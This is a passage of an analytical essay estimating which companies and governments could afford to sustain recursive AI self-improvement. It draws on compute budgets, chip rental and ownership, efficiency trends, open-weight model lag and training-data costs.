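Denain and Wu also asked whether a company behind the frontier can save money by learning what works from the leaders. If so, it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't. Total spending may be more informative than these shares, because following costs much less than leading even if a follower divides its budget in much the same way. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research computing as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, yet both Chinese companies still had models to sell.

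An organisation attempting recursive self-improvement might save money this way in its first few rounds. Once it reaches the frontier, each further round depends on improvements that no one has published. OpenAI's budget is therefore a better guide than MiniMax's to the cost of a sustained attempt.

### Researchers, human and artificial

The 2024 figures date from before companies gave much research to agents, which are now a substantial cost. The agents that worked on Anthropic's supervision problem used about $18,000 of computing over 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, running 10,000 agents around the clock would cost about $2 billion a year. Some of the $18,000 probably paid for the agents' experiments, so their thinking alone would cost less. Usage at OpenAI gives a similar estimate. Its records show that its heaviest users use $7,000 of inference a day, and a thousand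 people doing the same would cost $1.75 billion over 250 working days.

Anthropic spends less on staff than on computing, as figures from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public show. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million on that revenue for the first half of the year, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). The remaining $8 billion covered everything else, including salaries, share awards, marketing and offices. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, many of whom do not work on research. Companies also have to pay for data, and the amount depends largely on how much data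 they can generate themselves.

The companies have not published a full breakdown of research spending by labour, data, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues list this as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject. Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they allocate their computing, which would provide part of the missing information.

### A worked budget

The following budget uses invented round numbers. Suppose a company plans a $500 million final run, and that final runs take a tenth of its research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

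| Item | Assumption | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Given | $0.5 billion |
| Experiments and other research computing | Nine times the final run | $4.5 billion |
| AI researchers | 10,000 agents at $22.50 an hour | $2.0 billion |
| Human staff | 2,000 people at $750,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Total, without data | | $8.5 billion |

Research computing alone comes to $5 billion, ten times the price of the run, and the whole budget is 17 times that price. The third row may count some experiments twice, and removing the overlap might lower the total to $7 billion. A company that raised $1 billion, twice the $500 million price of training a frontier model, would still have far too little. After setting aside money for the run, it could pay for only a ninth of the experiments needed to decide what to train, and it would have nothing left for staff.

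The cost also recurs every year, and it has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If the split stays the same in 2026, about $25 billion of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing will go on research.

Anthropic's accounts give a similar figure. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers and most of it went on research. If research takes between half and two-thirds of the current bill of $40 billion a year, that is $20 billion to $27 billion. The split may have shifted since June, but the two companies' figures are close enough to suggest that keeping up with the leaders in late 2026 takes roughly $25 billion of research computing a year. If a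 tenth of that goes on final runs, they cost $2.5 billion a year in total.

Recursive self-improvement may cost less than the leaders spend, since they could be wasting a good deal of that money. However, they are the only organisations whose AI is known to be doing a large share of frontier research, and any estimate of a much lower cost has to assume a different method.

### Who pays

Anthropic's money comes from customers and investors. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue did not cover its computing costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion and computing costs were $5.6 billion. The company also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, after raising $65 billion in May, and expected its share sale to bring in about $100 billion more. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its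 S-1*, the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If this is right, people who buy the shares are helping to pay for an attempt to build self-improving AI.

OpenAI has relied more on investors. Its 2025 accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. That left an operating loss of nearly $21 billion to cover, more than four times what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

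Google and Meta can pay for their AI divisions out of profits from advertising and other businesses, so they need to persuade fewer people to fund them. But even they are approaching a limit on what they can spend. Spending on AI chips and data centres was nearing $1 trillion a year in 2026 and used up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies behind it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

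Suppliers want commitments for later years as well as payment for this one. Tully totals seven of Anthropic's infrastructure agreements at $630 billion, while Downing and Mowshowitz put the company's commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of Tully's total, or $441 billion, which is about eleven years of computing at the late-2026 rate. A developer planning a long attempt must therefore commit to most of its cost before anyone knows whether the loop will sustain itself. Very few companies have customers and investors who will back such a commitment.

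### Owning chips and renting them

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google had roughly 5 million, more than any other company, because it designs its own chips as well as buying Nvidia's. About 5.8 million belonged to everyone else outside the top five, including SpaceX, the smaller cloud companies and every buyer in China.

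But chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while many of Google's chips serve cloud customers or run systems that have little to do with frontier AI, such as video recommendation.

Renting chips makes it much easier to start. The 120-day run on 65,000 chips costs about $370 million at $2 per chip per hour. Building a data centre for it would cost about $2.4 billion, if the chips and related equipment cost $30,000 per chip (an assumed price) and make up 80% of the total. The renter needs less than a sixth of that and is not left with a data centre if the model fails. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, while using almost $9 billion of computing.

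Renting doesn't make it much easier to continue. A developer that needs chips every month for several years ends up paying for most of the data centre, plus the owner's profit. Rental prices can also rise. Epoch AI found that the price of an hour on a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thought that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. If the full $15 billion went to Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of the second site, but Epoch AI suspects that it still includes a large premium.

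The owners often compete with the companies that rent their chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent chips to Anthropic and develop their own AI. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by these three companies. An owner that believed its customer was a few months from self-improving AI would have a strong reason to keep the chips for itself when the contract ended. Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips for data centres that other companies operate, which gives it more control but loses some of the financial advantage of renting.

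At the end of 2025, there were probably still enough chips left for a newcomer to rent. The five developers with the most computing power together used less than half the world's supply, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%. But the share left for others may shrink. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their stock each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% after five, leaving newcomers to bid for the rest.

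### Which organisations are within reach

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, including what they used to serve customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
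| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly direct because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of the year. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's computing power the AI division received. The order of the first two could easily be reversed.

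OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train the strongest models, and each had more than a million H100-equivalents by the central estimates. All three have a way to pay for the next round. Google DeepMind has the most secure supply of compute because its parent makes chips, owns data centres and does not depend on renting them from another company.

**Some companies have comparable chips but weaker models.** Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, each had at least half a million H100-equivalents but were not leading on model quality. Meta decided in 2025 to prioritise frontier AI and offered top researchers very high pay. SpaceX was expanding its second Memphis site towards 1.4 million H100-equivalents while renting the first to Anthropic. Renting it out may make business sense, but it suggests that SpaceX did not believe it could make better use of those chips itself. Microsoft and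 Amazon also belong in this group if owning chips is enough. Epoch AI knows little about the size of their own frontier projects but thinks those projects could already have a lot of compute. Oracle also owns a great many chips but mainly rents them to others, so it would first have to assemble a research organisation.

**Chinese developers** train competitive models even though American export controls restrict which chips they can buy. MiniMax and Z.ai have published their research budgets, and both spent less in a year than OpenAI spent on research computing in three weeks of 2024. Others, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, have not listed their shares and publish less about their costs. Epoch AI describes open-weight models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders in quality, so their makers clearly achieve a lot with the chips they have. Sustaining research at the frontier is harder,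 and no single Chinese developer has shown that it has enough chips to do it. Chinese buyers together own some of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the top five owners. If the government pooled the Chinese share, one national project might have as much computing as OpenAI had in 2025, but other Chinese developers would have very little left.

**New companies founded to pursue self-improvement** include Recursive Superintelligence, and Sakana AI's RSI Lab is a similar project inside an older company. Some of these ventures can attract large investments before they have anything to sell. If one raised $1 billion and spent it all on renting chips, it could have 57,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, or 44,000 after a 30% price rise. That is about five to seven times the research computing budget of Z.ai or MiniMax, but around 3% of the computing OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.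 The $1 billion would cover about two weeks at the $25 billion a year the leaders now spend on research. A company like this can start an attempt and run thousands of small experiments. To keep going with today's methods, it would need a result impressive enough to raise ten or twenty times as much money, probably within a year.

A few governments could spend $25 billion a year without having to earn it back. But a state that wants to do this in 2027 still has to get its chips from the same owners, or seize them, and recruit researchers whom private companies pay very well. No government is among the five developers in Epoch AI's table. A medium-sized state programme could go unnoticed in the ownership data, because Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the smaller buyers, but a programme on OpenAI's scale would be much harder to miss.

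### How many could keep going?

Who can pay for an attempt depends on what an organisation must already have and what it could plausibly obtain. Each row below loosens the requirement, so it includes every organisation from the rows above.

| Requirement | Organisations added | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| One of the strongest models now, and about a million H100-equivalents or more | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 3 |
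| At least 500,000 H100-equivalents in use, whatever the quality of its models | Meta, SpaceXAI | 5 |
| Enough chips of its own to redirect to frontier research | Microsoft, Amazon | 7 |
| Chips that a government could pool | A Chinese national project | 8 |
| About $140 million a year for research computing | MiniMax, Z.ai and any company that can raise or earn this much | Probably dozens |

With today's methods, between three and eight organisations could probably sustain an attempt, and five is a reasonable central estimate. The American government does not raise the count, because it would almost certainly work through a company already included. Including an eighth organisation is the most speculative, because it requires assuming that the Chinese government would take chips from firms that are using them profitably.

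This range depends much more on the size of the research budget than on model quality. Dropping the requirement for a leading model adds only Meta and SpaceXAI, and counting companies that would have to redirect their chips adds only two more. If an attempt needs $25 billion a year, there are only a few candidates, but if what MiniMax spends is enough, they include many firms that no regulator has thought of as frontier developers.

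The same criterion can also reduce the count. If the leaders' research computing tripled or quadrupled again, it would cost $75 billion to $100 billion a year by late 2027. Anthropic's $122 billion would then last little more than a year without further revenue or investment. SpaceXAI and Microsoft would have to decide whether to pay that much to compete with their own tenants.

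## Do falling costs let more organisations in?

The leaders' budgets keep rising, but matching what they did a few years ago keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. If the capability needed for recursive self-improvement gets cheaper in the same way, an organisation that can't afford an attempt now may be able to afford one later.

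### Who gains when training gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms need less arithmetic for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of this fall. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford any given capability. The *performance effect* is that each developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

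Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run, and a model that can run experiments unaided costs $500 million to train. Only the richest developer can train it. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the model costs $50 million and the second developer can train it too, but the richest can now train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. After a further fiftyfold improvement, the original model costs $1 million and even the poorest developer can afford it, though the richest is still the first to reach any new level of capability.

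A leader can lose this advantage if extra capability stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could improve them very little, and cheaper training let everyone else catch up. But in algorithmic trading, even a small gain in speed can be worth a lot, so a leader can stay dominant with a tiny lead. AI research shows no sign yet of a limit like the one for reading digits.

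The simple version of the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new methods, and that each uses only models it trained itself. None of this was true in 2026. Suppose that every year a leader's training budget triples, as OpenAI's spending on computing was doing, while a smaller company's stays the same and efficiency triples for both. The leader's effective compute then grows ninefold a year and the smaller company's threefold, so the smaller company falls another six months behind every year. Secret methods also favour the leaders. Open-weight models help everyone else, because an organisation can download a model it could not have afforded to train.

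### How fast does the price fall?

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today will need 1/27 of the compute in three years and cost about $37 million. If efficiency improves only 1.5 times a year, it will cost about $296 million. MiniMax, which has roughly $32 million a year for final runs, could nearly afford the capability at $37 million but not at $296 million.

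The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected cover an even wider range. Some apply only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and others to the whole process of building a model. The last column of this table adds the long-run improvement in chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.41 each year.

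| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Cost after three years, chip prices steady | Cost if chips also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | $296 million | $105 million |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | $64 million | $23 million |
| 3 times | Pretraining, one rate for all sizes | $37 million | $13 million |
| 3.5 times | Whole process, lower estimate | $23 million | $8 million |
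| 10 times | Whole process, higher estimate | $1 million | $0.4 million |

The last column may understate costs for anyone renting chips soon. If rents rose by 30%, as they did in early 2026, and stayed high without an offsetting improvement in chips, the $37 million cost would become $48 million. Better chips will probably lower costs again over several years, but perhaps not in time for a newcomer planning a run in 2027.

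All these prices cover only the final training run. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took a tenth of the research computing. At that ratio, the $37 million run would require a research programme with a total computing cost of $370 million, though a follower that needs fewer experiments would spend less.

The rate of efficiency progress also matters for the leader. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether AI progress on fixed chips would accelerate by itself, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. So faster efficiency progress would let newcomers in sooner, but it also makes the leader more likely to have accelerated before they arrive. If costs fell tenfold a year, a capability that costs $1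 billion today would cost $1 million in three years, and the leader's progress could accelerate in that time.

### Do small developers gain as much from new methods?

The gap between 1.5 and 2.5 in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They wanted to know which inventions explained an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still gave less than a hundredfold.

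To look for the rest, they trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extended to the larger training runs of 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold saving in compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gives a further 3.7-fold saving at that scale. With smaller improvements included, the total is about 3,360-fold. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as twentyfold, which is less than chips improved over a typical decade.

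A toy formula in the appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how this could keep newcomers out. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. They consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Here better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them. If *A* rises from 10 to 100, a laboratory with *T* = 100 goes from 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 100 × 100 = 10,000, a tenfold gain. A laboratory with *T* = 10 stays at 10 × 10 = 100.

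The formula also sets a minimum amount of compute for each level of capability. With *A* = 10, a capability of 1,000 takes 100 units of compute. Better algorithms can reduce this to about 32 units, the square root of 1,000, but no further. The laboratory with 10 units could therefore never reach 1,000, however good the published methods became, whereas under the usual formula it could do so once *A* reached 100.

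Small developers may also have trouble finding methods whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods can look unimpressive in a small test, and may even make a small model worse. They also suggest that much of the apparent progress came from growing training budgets, which made existing inventions more valuable. If so, the leaders' growing budgets have produced some of the savings that newcomers hope for, and further savings would come more slowly if those budgets stopped growing.

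Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same results differently. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small run, although university groups do some of this. If compute became scarce for a long time, or if someone told an AI to improve itself on a fixed set of chips, researchers or the AI might look for small-run methods and find them. On this reading, the past advantage of large developers reflects where people looked, and is weaker evidence of what a well-organised small developer could find.

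The experiments can't show which reading is right. Gundlach and colleagues trained no Transformer larger than 29 million parameters for the comparison, and they got their figures for 2023 by extending the trend to runs more than a million times larger than those at which their fitted curves begin. They also covered methods only up to 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

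Their "small scale" is also far smaller than a company would use. At $2 per chip-hour and the 25% utilisation used earlier, $37 million buys about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute of their 2023 benchmark. The 1.5-fold rate therefore applies mainly to universities and hobbyists. A company like MiniMax works at a scale where the Transformer's full advantage has long been available, so it would be held back only if newer methods need much larger runs than that. Nobody has published evidence on whether they do.

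### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models offer a direct check on how quickly capability spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Two earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind when they were released.

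Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026, compared with three months in October 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the strongest open model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

These lags are much shorter than one would expect from the differences in spending. OpenAI's research computing budget was 23 times Z.ai's. If capability depended only on spending and efficiency, and efficiency tripled every year, Z.ai would need nearly three years to make up the difference. The lag would be shorter if OpenAI's budget was also growing, because OpenAI would have built its older models with less money. It would be about 17 months if the budget tripled every year, and still 11 months if efficiency also improved tenfold a year, the fastest rate in the table.

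Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the index after an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but no published rate of efficiency progress comes near an elevenfold reduction in training compute in six months.

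Followers must therefore have some other advantage. They benefit in several ways from others having gone first. They can skip the leaders' dead ends, and some have probably used distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the strength of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, to competent scaling of data, algorithms and tools that were already known.

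The lag may also be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. The private figure is also much closer to the 11 months expected from spending and a very fast rate of efficiency progress.

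Old tests also hide differences between models, because two scores near the maximum can't be far apart. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 scored within two points of GPT-4o on a set of 2024 benchmarks, but that is weak evidence of how either would do on the harder work that came later.

### Can a model three months behind do AI research?

A model's lag on a general index is weak evidence of its lag in research, partly because the lag varies by skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched the best models from four months earlier on a set of short cybersecurity tasks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged the same model significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Research requires long stretches of work in which early mistakes spoil later results, so an average over short questions could easily understate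 the gap.

The most relevant measure available is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates this from software and research tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models were also improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed ones. If those rates continued, the gap on this measure would close in about 11 months, though developers of open models may find progress easier while they can follow what others have already done.

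Even a lag of a few months could matter a great deal in research. In TasteVal, the models' efficiency with experimental compute had been doubling about every three months. If open models trail there by 93 days, as they do on Raschka's index, the organisations using them, which usually have less compute to begin with, need about twice as much experimental compute for the same result. If the lag is six to seven months, as in cybersecurity, they need more than four times as much.

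Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That matters more for research than for most uses, because a company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor. Downloadable models therefore probably lag behind the leaders' internal models by more than any of these figures, and outsiders can't measure the lag.

### A fixed bar or a moving one?

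Falling costs help newcomers most if the capability they need stays the same while its price drops. This is true of some capabilities, such as attacking software. In a test described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. The attacks work on those versions whether or not a stronger model exists.

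There is a good case that self-improvement also has a fixed threshold. Automating research means matching human researchers, whose abilities don't rise each time a leading company releases a better model. The condition Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on a developer's own returns, not on its rivals' progress. In principle, a company could meet it with a model two years behind the frontier.

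If the requirements for building self-improving AI stay fixed, waiting could make it much more affordable. Experiments are mostly training runs, so the whole research computing budget might fall in cost at the same rate as training. In that case, if efficiency tripled every year and chip prices held steady, research that cost a leading developer roughly $25 billion a year in late 2026 would cost about $0.9 billion a year in 2029, which many large companies and governments could afford. If efficiency instead improved by 1.5 times a year, the same research would still cost $7.4 billion a year.

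One objection is that ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli notes that AI researchers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. For a while this hurts the leader more than the follower, because a company with a weaker model can still make easy improvements, many of them published. But those improvements only help it catch up, and once it runs out of known methods, it faces the same hard problems the leader did, with a much smaller budget.

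The standard also keeps rising for a company that has to earn its research money. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by 11 November its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That eight-point gain equals the average gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models, so a follower that had just caught up with Fable 5.1 would have been a typical distance behind again within weeks. Followers can still find customers, but they have to charge less, which leaves them less to spend on the next round of research. Mozilla, for example, puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another index, at 60% of the price.

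The bar for starting an attempt is largely fixed, so falling costs should keep adding organisations that can start. The bar for sustaining one is harder to classify as fixed or moving. A government that needs no customers could treat it as fixed and wait for costs to fall, unless the floor in the toy formula turns out to be real. A company that depends on sales has to keep pace with the leader. For arrivals, the bar moves by definition because they are racing the leader.

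OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it met that target and released the model at once, and open models still lagged by three to seven months, as they do now, anyone could download something comparable between June and October of that year. Running 10,000 copies around the clock would still cost about $2 billion a year at late-2026 prices, not counting any large experiments. The download would probably not include the model's training data, since none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its data.

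## How far does data that others cannot get keep newcomers out?

Developers that keep their training data private may be protecting an advantage or avoiding copyright suits, and outsiders can't tell which. If a newcomer can pay for data that works as well, data is just another cost. Otherwise, the lack of it could stop even a government that had the chips.

This table runs from the data that is easiest to copy to the data that is hardest.

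| Data | What it teaches a model | How a newcomer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Language, general knowledge, published research methods | Download it |
| Paid expert work | How professionals do specialised tasks and judge the results | Hire similar experts |
| Training environments | How to finish long tasks, by trial and error | Buy them or build them |
| Customer records | What people use the model for and where it fails | Attract users, or buy records from other firms |
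| A developer's own research records | Which experiments to run and which ideas have already failed | Do the research |

### What a newcomer can buy

The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, according to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Newcomers can download large collections of web text that others have already filtered, and these include a great deal about AI research. Davidson points out in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, not only from the paper that introduced it.

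Expert work costs more. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits lawyers, doctors, scientists and other professionals to judge and improve models' answers. It pays them up to $200 an hour, and some of them used to work at firms that refuse to share their data, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (TechCrunch, 2025). Zhidongxi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to these contractors. At those rates, a developer would pay about $300 an hour for the most expensive work, or about $30 million for 100,000 hours.

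Training environments take time as well as money to build. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize, a company that builds them, says each one targets a single failure in a frontier model and takes one engineer a week. At that rate, a thousand would keep twenty engineers busy for a year. AI tools can shorten this, as the employee at the Georgetown workshop found. But Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs also builds environments for frontier developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts holds the work back (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). Teaching a model to resist malicious instructions, for example, requires people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire.

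The vendors sell to almost anyone. Mercor's customers include newcomers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, citing Forbes, reports that the Chinese company Tencent prepared a request to American vendors for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also plans to open an Asian office to win more such clients.

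A developer can try to stop rivals from buying the same data by paying for exclusive rights. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about China's data companies, mentions reports of such deals. But each contract covers one dataset, and the people who made it can usually make something similar for another buyer. Politics could be a more serious obstacle for Chinese developers. Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in December 2026 the founders of two competing vendors attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone to copy American models.

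Buying data is easier than judging its quality. Huxiu reports that model developers now train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted vendors whose data was poor. Even popular tests can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after an audit of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A developer with little compute for experiments can't check its purchases as thoroughly, so it probably gets less useful data for the same money.

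Customer records are harder to buy in the right form. Huxiu gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. When one founder with a profitable application asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested dropping the product and selling the data. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost a newcomer only a few million dollars, but they would show how people used someone else's product. To learn where its own model fails in real work, the newcomer needs users, and it needs a good enough model to attract them.

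The leading AI companies have many users, but they can't train on everything those users do. Davidson notes that they currently win business clients by promising never to train on their data. Some clients don't rely on such promises. The Information reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen had restricted their use of Anthropic's products because of fears about data. Davidson expects many firms to sell their data eventually, perhaps for shares in the AI company, or to accept a model that trains on their data and works only for them. Until they do, the leaders' advantage in customer records is smaller than one would expect from their sales.

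### Data spending next to compute spending

The highest estimate of spending on outside data comes from *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge. Investors and industry insiders put the total at more than $10 billion for the year, nearly all of it from about five companies, which would average roughly $2 billion each.

The $10 billion figure looks high. Two of the biggest vendors, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and Mercor took in less than $614 million. Even if all of that came from AI developers, it would be little more than a quarter of the $10 billion. Anthropic's costs also leave little room for an average share. Epoch AI infers that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Spending $2 billion on outside data would have left only $0.9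 billion for staff and everything else. The industry may well have spent several billion dollars in total, including purchases from smaller vendors and one-off licences.

Spending on data grew quickly in 2026. Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from model developers. Anthropic reportedly considered spending over $1 billion on training environments, according to AllMind's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or about $25 billion a year. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would add about 4% to that.

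Developers buy data from outside vendors, but they also use their own chips to generate it. Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute. If the same fraction applied to the $25 billion a year that a leader spends on research computing, the leader would spend $5 billion generating data, probably more than any developer pays outside vendors. Much of the cost of data is therefore already included in the compute budget.

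Data takes a larger share of a small budget, since an environment costs the same to build whoever uses it. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That averages $83 million per developer, which is more than half of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. However, MiniMax may spend far less than the average, and the $500 million figure is third-hand. Two entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

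### If most progress is progress in data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Epoch AI acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer, because the category includes better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few recent changes to algorithms had much effect, and that most of the gain came from training on material closer to the tasks developers care about. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better.

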